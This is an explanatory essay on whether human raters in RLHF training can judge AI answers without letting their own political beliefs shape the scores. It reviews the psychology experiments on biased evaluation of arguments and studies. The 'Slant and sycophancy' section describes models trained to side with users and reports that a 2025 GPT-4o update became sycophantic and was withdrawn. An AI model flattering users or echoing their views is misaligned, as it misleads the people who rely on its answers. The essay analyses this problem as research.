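# Can human raters set aside their own beliefs when judging AI answers?

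## What a rater of AI answers is asked to judge

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. The resulting model can continue almost any passage, including false and abusive ones, so developers train it further to make it a useful assistant. One of the main methods for this later stage, called post-training, is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judge the model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers like the ones they judged to be good.

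A rater is anyone who scores AI answers or picks the better of two, whether a paid worker or an ordinary user. Developers generally want ratings to reflect how good an answer is. But raters usually already have a view on subjects like abortion or gun control, and may score an answer higher because it agrees with that view. Referees of scientific papers, teachers marking essays and jurors face much the same difficulty. With AI, biased ratings can also bias the product.

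### From a choice to a trained model

Suppose a user asks whether their state should require a licence to buy a handgun. Training on that prompt goes roughly as follows.

1. The model writes two or more answers.
2. A rater reads them and marks which is better. If several raters judge the same answers, the developer combines their verdicts, for instance by majority vote.
3. The developer collects many such choices, the preference data, and uses them to train a second model, the reward model, which predicts how raters would score any answer, including answers that no person has read.
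4. The original model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) outlines the method in much the same way. Some variants skip the reward model and train directly on the choices, so whatever is in the choices reaches the AI model either way.

Step 2 records very little of the rater's thinking. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, raters often mark their choice on a five-point scale from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", or on an eight-point scale that doesn't allow ties, and developers may then reduce the mark to a plain A or B. The chosen answer need not be correct, only better than the alternatives shown. A rater who picks answer A because it is clearer and a rater who picks it because it favours licensing leave identical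 records. A preference label is therefore "not a direct measurement of output quality" (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026, *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*).

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a technical report on a reasoning model, gives the most detailed recent account of how much training still depends on human judgments. People are largely no longer needed where a computer can check the result. Executable tests grade code, and simple rules check whether an answer obeyed an instruction such as "use fewer than 10 words". For factual questions, a language model grades answers against reference answers that the company prepared in advance by search and verification. Other AI judges score safety and style. Microsoft AI uses human ratings to train a reward model, which learns only from the scores, from 1 to 5, that annotators from several vendors give to answers side by side.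 The company uses the reward model for general helpfulness, where no mechanical check exists. In one audit, 87.8 percent of the answers that broke safety policy still got a score of 3 or more from the reward model, so a safety judge can overrule it.

Other laboratories disclose less, but they too report a mixture. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its model Claude, which states the values it wants the model to have. Claude uses this document to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses, so the AI does the rater's job in that case. Yet Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 still lists "preference selection" first among the tasks of its crowd workers. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* and a later summary of Gemini's training data by Google (2026) also mention human-preference data.

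Ordinary users have become raters as well. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company added thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from ChatGPT users to the signals it used to train an April 2025 update of GPT-4o. The votes supplemented the main reward signal. Lambert calls the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models unknown.

Human opinion's overall share in training may not matter much for contested subjects. No executable test can check an answer about gun licensing, so reward models and AI judges do most of the scoring, and human opinion probably has more influence there than its overall share suggests.

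### Agreement, quality and the belief effect

An experimenter could write two answers to the licence question, one concluding that the state should require a licence and the other that it should not. Both answers could be the same length, cite equally careful studies, concede one point to the other side, and claim no more than their evidence supports.

*Quality* is what the developer asks the rater to judge apart from the answer's position, such as accuracy, evidence, reasoning or usefulness. *Agreement* is the match between the answer's position and the rater's own belief. (Annotation researchers also use the word for how often raters concur with one another, which is not the meaning here.) The two answers are equal in quality but differ in agreement for any rater with a view on licensing. The *belief effect* is how much agreement changes a quality rating when quality stays fixed. If a supporter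 of licensing gives the favourable answer 6 out of 7 and the unfavourable one 5, the belief effect is one point.

That holds only if the two answers are equally good, and no two texts on opposite sides of a question are exactly equal in quality. The usual solution is to recruit raters from both camps. Suppose the pro-licence answer is slightly better, by an amount *d* that both camps notice. Supporters of licensing will rate it above the anti-licence answer by *d* + *b*, where *b* is the effect of belief. Opponents will rate the anti-licence answer above the pro-licence one by *b* − *d*. Averaging the two gaps cancels *d* and leaves *b*.

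To find out whether a given *b* is large or small, the experimenter also needs weak versions of both answers, with a bad inference or an irrelevant study put in. Quality and agreement then vary independently, and a simple formula describes the ratings:

rating = *a* + *q* × quality + *b* × agreement

Score quality as 0 for a weak answer and 1 for a strong one, and agreement as 0 for an answer on the opposite side and 1 for an answer on the rater's own side. Then *a* is the rating of a weak answer the rater disagrees with, *q* is what good argument adds, and *b* is what agreement adds. An invented rater with *a* = 3, *q* = 2 and *b* = 1 would give these scores:

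| | Opposite side | Rater's own side |
|---|---|---|
| Weak answer | 3 | 4 |
| Strong answer | 5 | 6 |

A rater who sets beliefs aside has *b* = 0, and the two columns are the same. The invented rater considers both quality and position, but gives position half as much weight. A rater can also have a negative *b* by overcorrecting in favor of the other side, so a group whose average *b* is zero may contain people who err in both directions.

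Quality and agreement must vary independently. If supporters of licensing saw mostly strong answers in favour and weak answers against, quality and agreement would rise and fall together, and no amount of data could separate their effects on the rating. The formula also assumes that agreement adds the same amount to the ratings of weak and strong answers. Where that looks doubtful, a researcher can add a term for the interaction between quality and agreement.

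Even a modest *b* can matter a great deal when raters choose between answers. The invented rater would always pick a strong answer from the wrong side (5) over a weak one from the right side (4), and so would look quite fair in that comparison. But between two equally good answers, the same rater would always pick the one from the right side. Such near-ties are not unusual, since the answers often come from the same model or close relatives. Lambert reproduces two answers, very close in content, from two test versions of ChatGPT.

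### Why a gap between groups is not enough

Comparing the average ratings of liberals and conservatives is much easier than running the two-factor test. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate a model's answers to prompts about gender. Conservatives scored the answers about 27 percent higher on emotional awareness than liberals did. This could mean that conservatives rewarded answers they agreed with.

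The data can neither support that reading nor rule it out. The statistical model that Ali and colleagues fitted includes each rater's country, gender, age, politics and ethnicity, but not which side an answer took or how good it was by some outside standard. They wanted to know how models change when different groups supply the ratings, so they needed only the gap itself. Conservatives may have used the upper end of the scale more, which would be a difference in *a* in the formula above. Or they may have had a different idea of emotional awareness and applied it evenly to answers they liked and disliked.

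Raters can also disagree for less obvious reasons. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out that people often respond without holding a real opinion, and that two people can read the same question differently. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that stressful working conditions shift what raters reward. This is so far only a hypothesis with a plan for testing it. If they are right, and one group of raters worked under worse conditions than another, the result could look like a difference of belief.

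The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose supporters and opponents of licensing all rate the four answers in the table's design, and everyone has the invented rater's *b* of 1. Both groups average 4.5, so the gap between them is zero even though every rater favours their own side.

### Facts, arguments and values

What it means to set a belief aside depends on the question and on what the developer wants raters for. Coyne distinguishes three roles. Raters may *extend* the developer's own judgement to cases the developer has no time for. They may supply *evidence* about something, such as whether a statement is true or what a community finds offensive. Or they may have some *authority* to decide how the system should behave, because they represent the public. In their 2022 work on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI's researchers stated openly that they were training the model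 towards their own preferences, and they screened candidate raters partly by how often they agreed with the researchers. In the same year, Anthropic's team mostly let crowd workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit.

Raters should use what they know when they judge checkable facts. The US federal ban on assault weapons expired in 2004, and a rater who knows this should mark down an answer that gives 2014. Accuracy is part of quality, so the answers a well-informed rater agrees with are also the better ones, and asking that rater to ignore what they know would make the ratings worse. Here, setting a belief aside can only mean being willing to correct it, by looking the matter up when an answer contradicts one's memory and scoring by what one finds. A fair test therefore has to judge quality against the factual record, so that *b* measures whether raters mark down true answers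 they disbelieve. Microsoft AI uses reference answers, which remove the need to rely on the rater's beliefs. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends fact-checking and expert labels to counter the common error of preferring a fluent wrong answer.

The standard for judging the strength of an argument is clearer, though perhaps harder to meet. A bad argument can have a true conclusion. The rater's task is to decide how well the premises support the conclusion, regardless of whether the conclusion appeals to the rater, so *b* should be zero. However, a rater who has good grounds for thinking the conclusion false also has some reason to suspect that a premise is false, which justifies checking the premises more closely. If that check finds no problem, the score should not drop.

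Other questions concern values and have no agreed answer, such as how much inconvenience to gun owners a given reduction in deaths would justify. If the developer asks which answer the rater prefers, it is collecting the rater's values, and a rater who set them aside would have nothing to report. In Coyne's terms this is authority, with the raters as a sort of "mini-legislature". A positive *b* is then information about the public, provided the raters represent it. Some raters may also have no existing preference to report, since Ghafouri and colleagues argue that preferences made up on the spot are especially common in judgements of this kind. If the developer asks instead how clearly and fairly an answer lays out the options, *b* should be zero again. Even then, two raters may disagree about whether an answer left out an important consideration, because what they consider important depends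 partly on their values.

A real answer about gun licensing combines a claim about homicide rates, an inference from those rates to the law's effect, and a judgement about whether that effect justifies the law's drawbacks. A single overall score doesn't show how the rater judged each part. Under the InstructGPT instructions, raters had to ensure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne observes that this leaves them unsure whether to apply company policy, their own sense of those words or the community's. Coyne thinks many, if not most, published instructions have the same fault, and recommends rating each dimension separately, with instructions and raters chosen for that dimension. Researchers could then also estimate *b* separately for the facts and for the argument.

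### Slant and sycophancy

A belief effect in the ratings can produce two faults in the trained model: *slant*, a steady lean towards one political side whoever is asking, and *sycophancy*, a tendency to take the user's side. A researcher can tell them apart by asking the model the licence question twice, once as a user who mentions belonging to a gun club and once as a user who mentions campaigning for gun control. A slanted model leans the same way both times, while a sycophantic one changes sides to match the user. A model can also have both faults, leaning one way overall but further when the user leans that way too.

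The fault to expect depends on who rates the answers. Paid workers often judge answers to prompts that other people wrote. If most of them favour licensing, answers that favour it will tend to win whatever the user thinks, and the likely result is slant. When users rate answers to their own questions, supporters reward one position and opponents the other, and the conversation often shows which side the user is on. The model can then score well with both groups by matching its answer to the user's view, which is sycophancy. Because of this risk, Lambert mentions an open question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, about whether people should be allowed to rate answers to their own prompts. A politically balanced pool of raters might reduce slant, but it would do little about sycophancy if each rater rewarded answers that flattered their own views.

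OpenAI's experience with thumbs-up votes partly fits this account. The April 2025 update made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic, and the company began withdrawing it three days after release. OpenAI conceded that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses", but it had changed several things at once and blamed the combination. Agreeable responses can also include flattery and reassurance, as well as siding with the user's opinions. Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers had thought the model's behaviour slightly off, but the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and OpenAI followed their reaction and released it.

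## How a reader's beliefs change the rated quality of an argument

*Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979) reports the best-known experiment comparing readers with opposed views. The researchers argued that people with strong opinions accept evidence that supports their views at face value but examine opposing evidence critically, a habit they called biased assimilation. To test this, they gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same research to judge.

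### The death-penalty experiment

Guess and Coppock (2020), who later repeated the experiment, report that Lord and colleagues surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and kept 48 with strong and consistent views about the death penalty, 24 on each side. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it doesn't. One study followed murder rates over time and the other compared different places. The experimenters switched which method went with which finding, so neither side always had the better design.

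For each study, the student saw the result, then a description of the method along with some criticisms of it. The student then scored, from −8 to 8, how well the researchers had conducted the study and how convincing it was. These are the average scores for how well they had conducted it:

| | Supporters of the death penalty | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Study finding deterrence | 1.5 | −2.1 |
| Study finding no deterrence | −1.6 | −0.3 |
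| Gap in favour of own side | 3.1 | 1.8 |

The average of the two gaps, as in the gun-licence example, gives a belief effect of about 2.5 points on a scale 16 points long. For scores of how convincing the studies were, the effect is 2.7. Guess and Coppock ran the same procedure online in 2014 with 50 supporters and 68 opponents. The gaps were 3.2 and 2.8, so the belief effect was about 3.

Lord and colleagues also concluded that mixed evidence drives the two camps further apart. After reading both studies, supporters of the death penalty reported favouring it more, and opponents reported favouring it less. Guess and Coppock got the same self-reports but reject the conclusion. When they randomly gave people different amounts of evidence, beliefs moved in the direction of the evidence. Kuhn and Lao had already concluded in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) that genuine polarisation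 happens but is infrequent. The effect on ratings has held up better than the effect on attitudes. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) also found a substantial effect on ratings when people judged essays on two controversial issues.

Lord and colleagues didn't include deliberately bad versions of their two studies, so the experiment can't show whether 2.5 points is a lot.

### Good and bad arguments on eight political claims

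*For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality*, published in *Cognition* in 2025, reports three experiments by Deans-Browne and Singmann. In each experiment, Americans rated how true or false they thought eight political claims were, such as "abortion should be legal". They also rated the quality of one argument about each claim.

Hedrih (2025), in *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*, reports that the good arguments gave statistical or causal evidence, for example that the US rate of gun homicide is 25 times the average of 22 other rich countries. The bad arguments were circular or appealed to authority, popularity or tradition. Before the first two experiments, the researchers had 49 other people, most of them Democrats, compare the arguments side by side to check that the good ones looked better.

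Participants in the first experiment rated good arguments higher than bad ones, but the gap in ratings between arguments they agreed with and arguments they disagreed with was roughly three times as large. People who had just stated their opinions might have assumed that those opinions were supposed to count, so in the second experiment half the participants rated the arguments before giving their opinions. The order made no apparent difference, and the result held even though the second sample was considerably less educated.

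The ratio of three depends on how bad the bad arguments are and on which believers one compares. *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority* (Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues, 2024), a related conference paper, analysed responses from 152 Americans who gave their beliefs on a seven-point scale and rated 75-word arguments on a six-point scale. The largest quality effect was the 1.45-point gap between good arguments and appeals to authority. Each step towards stronger belief in a claim raised the rating of an argument for it by about 0.325 points and lowered the rating of an argument against it by the same amount. The belief scale has six steps from end to end, so the largest possible belief effect was 6 × 0.325 = 1.95 points, about a third more than the largest quality effect.

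That figure describes people at the ends of the scale. If the effect is linear, someone one step from neutral would rate an argument on their own side about 0.65 points higher than an equally good one on the other side. This is less than half the gap between a good argument and an appeal to authority. So belief outweighed quality for committed readers, but probably not for those with mild views.

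In a further experiment, reported in *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments...*, Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues (2025) asked 112 participants to judge how well the evidence supported the conclusion, which is closer to what an AI developer might ask of raters. Belief still changed ratings by 1.2 points from one end of the scale to the other, compared with 0.68 for quality. Quality had a smaller effect here, perhaps partly because the weak arguments contained real evidence that pointed both ways and made no appeals to authority.

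In both conference papers, belief shifted the ratings of better and worse arguments by about the same amount. This fits the simple formula in which a rating is the sum of separate contributions from quality and agreement. Belief also affected ratings outside American politics. *How Prior Attitudes Shape Argument Evaluation* (Yousefi, Deans-Browne and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 840 British adults, who rated identical arguments about immigration differently depending on their attitudes to immigrants.

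### The same sentences with opposite conclusions

An argument for gun control and an argument against it contain different facts, however carefully researchers match them. Each side may find the facts in its own argument more impressive for reasons unrelated to the conclusion. Deans-Browne and Singmann dealt with much of this problem in their third experiment, for which they recruited nearly equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans.

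Some of the arguments in that experiment were internally inconsistent, with part of the evidence supporting the conclusion and the rest opposing it. A similar study by Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues included one such argument about abortion. It opens with the claim that abortions are safe, followed by the objection that abortion makes human lives seem disposable, then an appeal to women's bodily autonomy and the conclusion that abortion should stay legal. According to Hedrih, the left-leaning and right-leaning versions in the third experiment used essentially the same sentences for each topic in a different order, followed by opposite conclusions.

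Left-leaning and right-leaning participants each gave higher ratings to the version that matched their politics. Stronger evidence in one version can't explain this, because both offered practically the same evidence. The order had to change with the conclusion, but a preference for one order would have shifted both groups' ratings in the same direction.

The participants also rated these inconsistent arguments above appeals to authority, which surprised the researchers. Deans-Browne told Hedrih that the inconsistent arguments "did not make much sense if you read them carefully". In the similar 2024 study, participants rated inconsistent arguments 0.66 points above appeals to authority and 0.79 points below good arguments. They had noticed that something was wrong with the inconsistent arguments, but they may have let strong individual statements make up for an incoherent case.

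### Are people with strong beliefs worse judges of quality?

A reader can favour one side and still be good at telling strong arguments from weak ones. Someone who adds two points to every argument for gun control will still rank those arguments in the right order. Deans-Browne and Singmann looked into this in a 2023 conference abstract, *Investigating the belief bias in everyday political reasoning*, and got different answers from two analyses of the same data.

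The researchers first analyzed the ratings as points on a continuous scale and found no evidence that belief changed the gap between ratings of good and bad arguments. In the second analysis, they reduced each rating to "good" or "bad" and applied signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell two things apart from their general readiness to say yes. By this measure, people were better at telling good arguments from bad ones when their beliefs were stronger. The researchers hadn't expected this. In experiments with syllogisms, which are short formal arguments with two premises and a conclusion, people can be worse at spotting invalid reasoning when the conclusion is believable.

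An invented example shows how the two analyses can give opposite results. A lukewarm reader calls 60 percent of good arguments good, and 40 percent of bad ones. A committed reader, judging arguments for their own side, calls 95 percent of good arguments good, and 80 percent of bad ones. The gap is wider for the lukewarm reader, at 20 percentage points against 15. But in signal detection theory, the difference between 80 and 95 percent counts for more than the difference between 40 and 60, because there is less room left near the top of the scale. The theory's standard measure of discrimination, *d′*, is therefore higher for the committed reader, at about 0.8 against 0.5.

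Deans-Browne and Singmann suggest that the two methods' different assumptions may explain the conflict, but they don't conclude which method is better. If the signal-detection result is right, strong opinions may do little harm when a rater compares two arguments for the same side, but a lot of harm when the arguments are for opposite sides. In that case, a developer who rejected every rater with strong views on abortion might lose some capable judges.

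### How belief gets into a rating

Readers may check an argument harder when they disagree with it. *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) reports two experiments in which people spent longer on arguments that contradicted their beliefs, tried harder to refute them, and judged them weaker as a result.

Readers who look harder for flaws in arguments they disagree with can give biased ratings even if every criticism is fair. Suppose two arguments have ten weak points each, and a reader finds three in the argument they agree with and eight in the one they disagree with. All eight criticisms are valid, but the scores are unfair because the reader missed seven flaws in the first argument and only two in the second. A rater's written reasons may not reveal this bias, since they can all be sound.

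Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues tested another explanation. An argument that readers agree with might remind them of other points in its favour, and so seem fuller than it is. If so, readers should later be more likely to say they recognise statements they agree with, whether or not they had read them. A surprise memory test didn't show this pattern consistently. The researchers concluded that people may fall back on their beliefs only when the memory task is difficult.

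### Liberals and conservatives

Ditto, Liu and colleagues, in *At Least Bias is Bipartisan*, combined 51 American experiments, with a total of 18,815 participants, to see whether one political side is more biased than the other. They included only experiments in which liberals and conservatives judged the same study, policy or behaviour and only its political significance changed. This excluded experiments that used persuasive essays with substantially different content.

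People judged information more favourably when it suited their politics, with an average correlation of *r* = 0.245. For two groups of equal size, this corresponds to a difference of about half a standard deviation. If the ratings follow bell curves, a randomly chosen rating of information that suits the rater's politics would be higher than one of information that doesn't about 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no bias. The correlation was almost the same for liberals (0.235) and conservatives (0.255).

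The effect varied widely, from almost zero in some experiments to 0.696 in one. The average may also be too high, because published experiments averaged 0.266 and unpublished ones 0.139, although a statistical check based on sample sizes found no sign of publication bias. Some of the experiments tested something else, such as whether people like a policy better when their own party proposes it. The experiments that changed the content of the information, which are closer to rating AI answers, averaged 0.236.

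In *False Equivalence*, Baron and Jost objected that the finding of equal bias doesn't follow from the data. They argued that the original researchers had chosen their topics and methods for other purposes, and in ways that tended to hide differences between left and right. Baron and Jost also denied that the measured effect was an irrational bias, and thought that intellectual virtues are more common among American liberals.

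In their reply, *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents*, Ditto, Clark and colleagues pointed out that the experiments covered many of the most contentious American issues, from abortion to tax policy. They also argued that the original researchers had less reason to want a particular answer, since few had set out to compare the two sides. But they agreed that the amount of bias probably varies by topic and over time, and said that their results don't settle the wider debate. Both groups showed a clear bias, so a developer couldn't escape the problem by hiring raters from only one party, even if the two groups aren't equally biased.

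Baron and Jost's denial that the effect is irrational matters more here, because it applies to every experiment described so far.

### When it is reasonable to doubt the evidence

If a study reported that smoking prevents lung cancer, most people would suspect a mistake before reading its methods, and they would be right to. Baron and Jost think the same reasoning applies to political beliefs. Ditto and colleagues quote them as saying that it is "perfectly rational to evaluate new information on the basis of prior beliefs".

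Bayes' rule makes this argument precise. The odds of a belief after new evidence equal its prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the belief is true divided by its probability if the belief is false.

Suppose two people read that a study found the death penalty to deter murder. The supporter was already 80 percent sure that it does, while the sceptic gave it only 20 percent. They agree about research in general: half of such studies are sound, a sound study gets the right answer 90 percent of the time, and an unsound one is no better than a coin toss. Each can now work out how likely a sound study was to report deterrence:

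- for the supporter, 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74
- for the sceptic, 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26

An unsound study would have reported the result with probability 0.5 in either case. Because sound and unsound studies are equally common, the chance that this study is sound is 0.74 / (0.74 + 0.5), or 60 percent, for the supporter and 0.26 / (0.26 + 0.5), or 34 percent, for the sceptic. Both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence, but they disagree about the quality of the study.

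But they should agree about how strongly the result supports deterrence. If the death penalty deters murder, the chance of this result is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7. If it doesn't, the chance is 0.3. The likelihood ratio is 7/3 for both readers, whatever they believed beforehand. The supporter's confidence in deterrence should rise from 80 to 90 percent and the sceptic's from 20 to 37 percent, so both move towards the evidence, as Guess and Coppock's participants did.

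The sceptic makes a mistake by marking the study down to 34 percent because of its result and then using that lower figure to decide how much the result should count. This counts the same prior belief twice, and would leave the sceptic at 30 percent instead of 37. Someone who did this with every study would be very slow to learn that they were wrong.

The example suggests that each side is partly right. A prior belief can legitimately affect whether a reader thinks a study is sound, as Baron and Jost say, but it should not affect the likelihood ratio, as Ditto and colleagues insist in their reply. However, Ditto and colleagues roughly equate the likelihood ratio with the perceived validity of the evidence, and the two differ in the example. A belief effect could therefore be reasonable if readers are asked whether a study is probably sound, and a mistake if they are asked how strongly the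 evidence supports the conclusion.

The excuse also gets weaker as the reader sees more of the work. If both readers check the methods and find features that are 19 times as common in sound studies as in unsound ones, the supporter's confidence that the study is sound rises to 97 percent and the sceptic's to 91 percent. The gap between them shrinks from about 25 points to 6.

### Which experiments the defence explains

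The defence works fairly well for the death-penalty experiment. The students had to judge how well strangers had done their research from only the experimenters' account of it, though that account included data and criticisms of the method. Some of the 2.5-point effect may have been reasonable suspicion. Nobody can say how much, because that depends on how sure each student was of their beliefs, their grounds for them, and how reliable they thought such studies usually are.

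Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues note that a belief effect need not be irrational. A reader might reasonably doubt an unfamiliar statistic, or trust a politician's judgement more after agreeing with that politician before. But this explains only some of their findings. They asked participants how well the evidence supported the conclusion, which is close to a question on which supporters and sceptics of the conclusion should agree. Some of the bad arguments in the first two experiments of 2025 also merely restated their conclusions, so they gave readers no evidence to doubt.

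Both versions of the reordered argument contain the same statements, so a reader who distrusts the ones in favour of abortion rights will find the same amount of doubtful material in each. But that reader might also think that the remaining statements outweigh them, and that the evidence as a whole favours the conclusion against abortion. The check shows that the difference in ratings came from the readers and not from the material, but it doesn't show that the readers were unreasonable.

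Ditto and colleagues describe other experiments in which the defence seems to fail. People were more willing to accept an ambiguous mark on a ballot as a valid vote if it was for their own candidate. They judged the same dirty campaign trick to be worse when the other party used it. When they watched the same video of a protest, they were more likely to see behaviour that met the legal definition of intimidation if they opposed the protesters' cause. Even a well-founded belief that the other party cheats more often has no bearing on whether a particular mark on a ballot counts as a vote.

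Most people seem to regard the death-penalty result as bias too. Ditto and colleagues gave each of 401 Americans a description of one of four kinds of findings. Of those who read about people rating a study's methods higher when they agreed with its results, 98 percent called this bias. That is good reason to think readers wouldn't endorse rating methods this way on reflection, though a poll can't show whether Bayes' rule allows it.

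A developer may have to worry about raters' beliefs affecting their scores even when the effect is reasonable. In *Blatant bias and blood libel*, the psychologist Hugo Mercier argues that using prior beliefs is sensible, but says that a tendency to find reasons for one's own side is still a bias in the statistical sense. If the supporter and the sceptic were raters, each could give an honest and well-reasoned score for soundness, but the score the developer received would still depend on which of them it had hired.

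## Whether expert referees rate evidence by its conclusion

Most of the readers described so far were students or members of the public, who don't judge research professionally. Before accepting a paper, a journal editor usually sends it to a few referees, researchers in the same field who assess its methods and recommend acceptance, revision or rejection. Referees have training, written criteria and a professional duty to be fair, so if expertise helps people set their beliefs aside, it should help referees.

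An experimenter can test referees by writing several versions of a paper with the same methods but different results, and sending each referee one version. The methods section should then get the same score in every version.

### Mahoney's five versions

In the 1970s, behaviourists used prizes and praise to change behaviour, for instance in classrooms. Other psychologists objected that a child who wins prizes for solving puzzles may lose interest in puzzles once the prizes stop. For *Publication Prejudices*, Mahoney (1977) wrote a short paper describing an invented experiment on this question. One group of preschool children earned toys for solving puzzles, two other groups didn't, and the paper compared the groups' interest in puzzles some weeks after the prizes had ended.

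Mahoney sent the paper to 75 guest referees of the *Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis*, a firmly behaviourist journal, and 67 returned a review. The referees thought it was a real submission to a collected volume. In one version, the children's interest held up after the rewards, as behaviourists would expect. In another, Mahoney swapped two groups in the graph and tables, so that the rewards seemed to have undermined the children's interest. A third version had no results, and Mahoney told those referees that the rest was still in preparation. The last two versions reported ambiguous results, followed by a discussion that interpreted them as supporting one side or the other.

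Referees scored each part of the paper from 0 (poor) to 6 (good). For the recommendation, 0 meant reject, 2 major revisions, 4 minor revisions and 6 accept. These are the averages:

| Version | Methods | Data presentation | Discussion | Contribution | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result supports behaviourists | 4.2 | 4.3 | – | 4.3 | 3.2 |
| Result contradicts behaviourists | 2.4 | 2.6 | – | 2.4 | 1.8 |
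| No results | 3.4 | – | – | 4.5 | 3.4 |
| Ambiguous, discussion supports behaviourists | 2.5 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Ambiguous, discussion contradicts behaviourists | 2.7 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 1.4 |

Referees rated the same methods roughly "adequate" when the result was welcome and "marginal" when it was unwelcome. One referee of the welcome version wrote "I find little to criticize", while a referee of the unwelcome version began "There are so many problems with this paper". Scores for the relevance of the topic, which doesn't depend on the results, hardly differed (5.2 and 4.9).

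The version without results, a rough baseline, received an average recommendation of 3.4. Compared with that, a welcome result did not raise the paper's rating, while an unwelcome one lowered it by about a point and a half.

A preference for clear or striking findings can't explain the gap in ratings between the first two versions. Both contained the same curves with different labels, so both showed a definite effect of rewards on the children, equal in size but opposite in direction.

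A typing error also provided a test of how closely the referees read. The methods section gave the number of children as eight, which can't be divided into the groups of three the paper described, and the tables listed twelve. The problem was pointed out by 25 percent of the referees who saw the welcome result and 71 percent of those who saw the unwelcome one. This fits Edwards and Smith's finding that people search harder for flaws in arguments they disagree with. But Mahoney hadn't planned this test, and the figures for the ambiguous versions fit that finding less well, since 54 percent noted the error when the discussion took the behaviourist side and 29 percent when it took the other.

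### How much did the referees agree with each other?

Mahoney measured agreement between referees with an intraclass correlation, which is 1 if they agree perfectly and around 0 if they agree no more than they would by chance. It was −0.07 for relevance, 0.03 for methods, −0.01 for the discussion, and 0.30 for data presentation, contribution and the recommendation. When Mahoney asked the referees afterwards to guess these figures, their average guess for each was close to 0.7.

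The near-zero figure for methods is a misleading measure of the referees' reliability. An intraclass correlation compares the differences between items with the differences between people scoring the same item. The items here were the five versions of the paper (Mahoney's published test statistics give the same coefficients when calculated on that basis). All five had the same methods, so there were no real differences for the referees to agree about, and even very good referees would have produced a figure near zero. A high figure would have been a sign of bias, since only differences in the results could have produced it.

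Methods scores varied among referees who read the same version, with a standard deviation between 1.5 and 2.4 points depending on the version. The score therefore depended about as much on which referee received the paper as on which of the two clear results it reported.

Mahoney's experiment had too few referees for scores that varied so much. His percentages imply that only 12 reviewed the welcome result and 14 the unwelcome one, so the true gap in methods scores could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 3.5 points.

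Mahoney also inferred the referees' beliefs from the journal they reviewed for, without asking them. Yet one referee, who had seen no results, wrote that the paper would be worth publishing only if the rewarded children's performance got worse, which is the opposite of what a loyal behaviourist should have hoped for. *Field Experiments in the Science of Science* (Boudreau), a survey of 52 randomised experiments on peer review, treats Mahoney's study as a precursor and not a precise estimate, mainly because of this uncertainty and the small groups.

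Even if every referee was a behaviourist, Mahoney had no group of critics of rewards to compare them with. As in the gun-licence example, he needed a second group to rule out that one version looked better to everyone, whatever their beliefs.

### A liking for positive results

Emerson, Warme, Wolf and colleagues (2010) ran a much larger experiment in medicine. They wrote two versions of a paper about an invented trial and sent them to 238 referees at two orthopaedic journals, of whom 210 returned a review. All the patients in the trial received antibiotics before an operation, and half also received them for the next 24 hours, according to *Journal bias*, Science News' report from the conference where the surgeon Seth Leopold presented the results. The positive version reported that one treatment worked better at preventing infection, while the other reported no clear difference. Both contained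 the same five deliberate errors in the same places.

The positive version did better on every measure:

| | Positive version | No-difference version |
|---|---|---|
| Referees recommending publication | 97.3% | 80.0% |
| Average score for identical methods | 8.24 | 7.53 |
| Average number of planted errors reported, out of five | 0.41 | 0.85 |

Most of the difference in recommendations came from one journal. At *The Journal of Bone and Joint Surgery*, 98 percent of referees recommended the positive version and 71 percent recommended the other version. At *Clinical Orthopaedics and Related Research*, the figures were 97 and 90 percent, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

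As in Mahoney's experiment, referees gave identical methods lower marks and found more errors in the less welcome paper. The two experiments may not show the same bias, however, because Emerson and colleagues varied whether the trial found a difference, not whether the referees believed in one. Surgeons were still debating the extra day of antibiotics, and Leopold had chosen the question because either answer would matter equally to patients. A surgeon who already thought the extra day pointless should have welcomed the no-difference result. If opinion was evenly divided, the effects of belief would largely have cancelled out in the averages, and the remaining gap would reflect a general preference for positive findings.

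Referees also have one fairly good reason to check a result of no difference more closely. A trial with too few patients or careless records will often miss a real effect, so a null result is some evidence of such faults, by the same Bayesian reasoning that may excuse the death-penalty students. This could justify extra checking of the null version, but not missing the same errors in the positive one.

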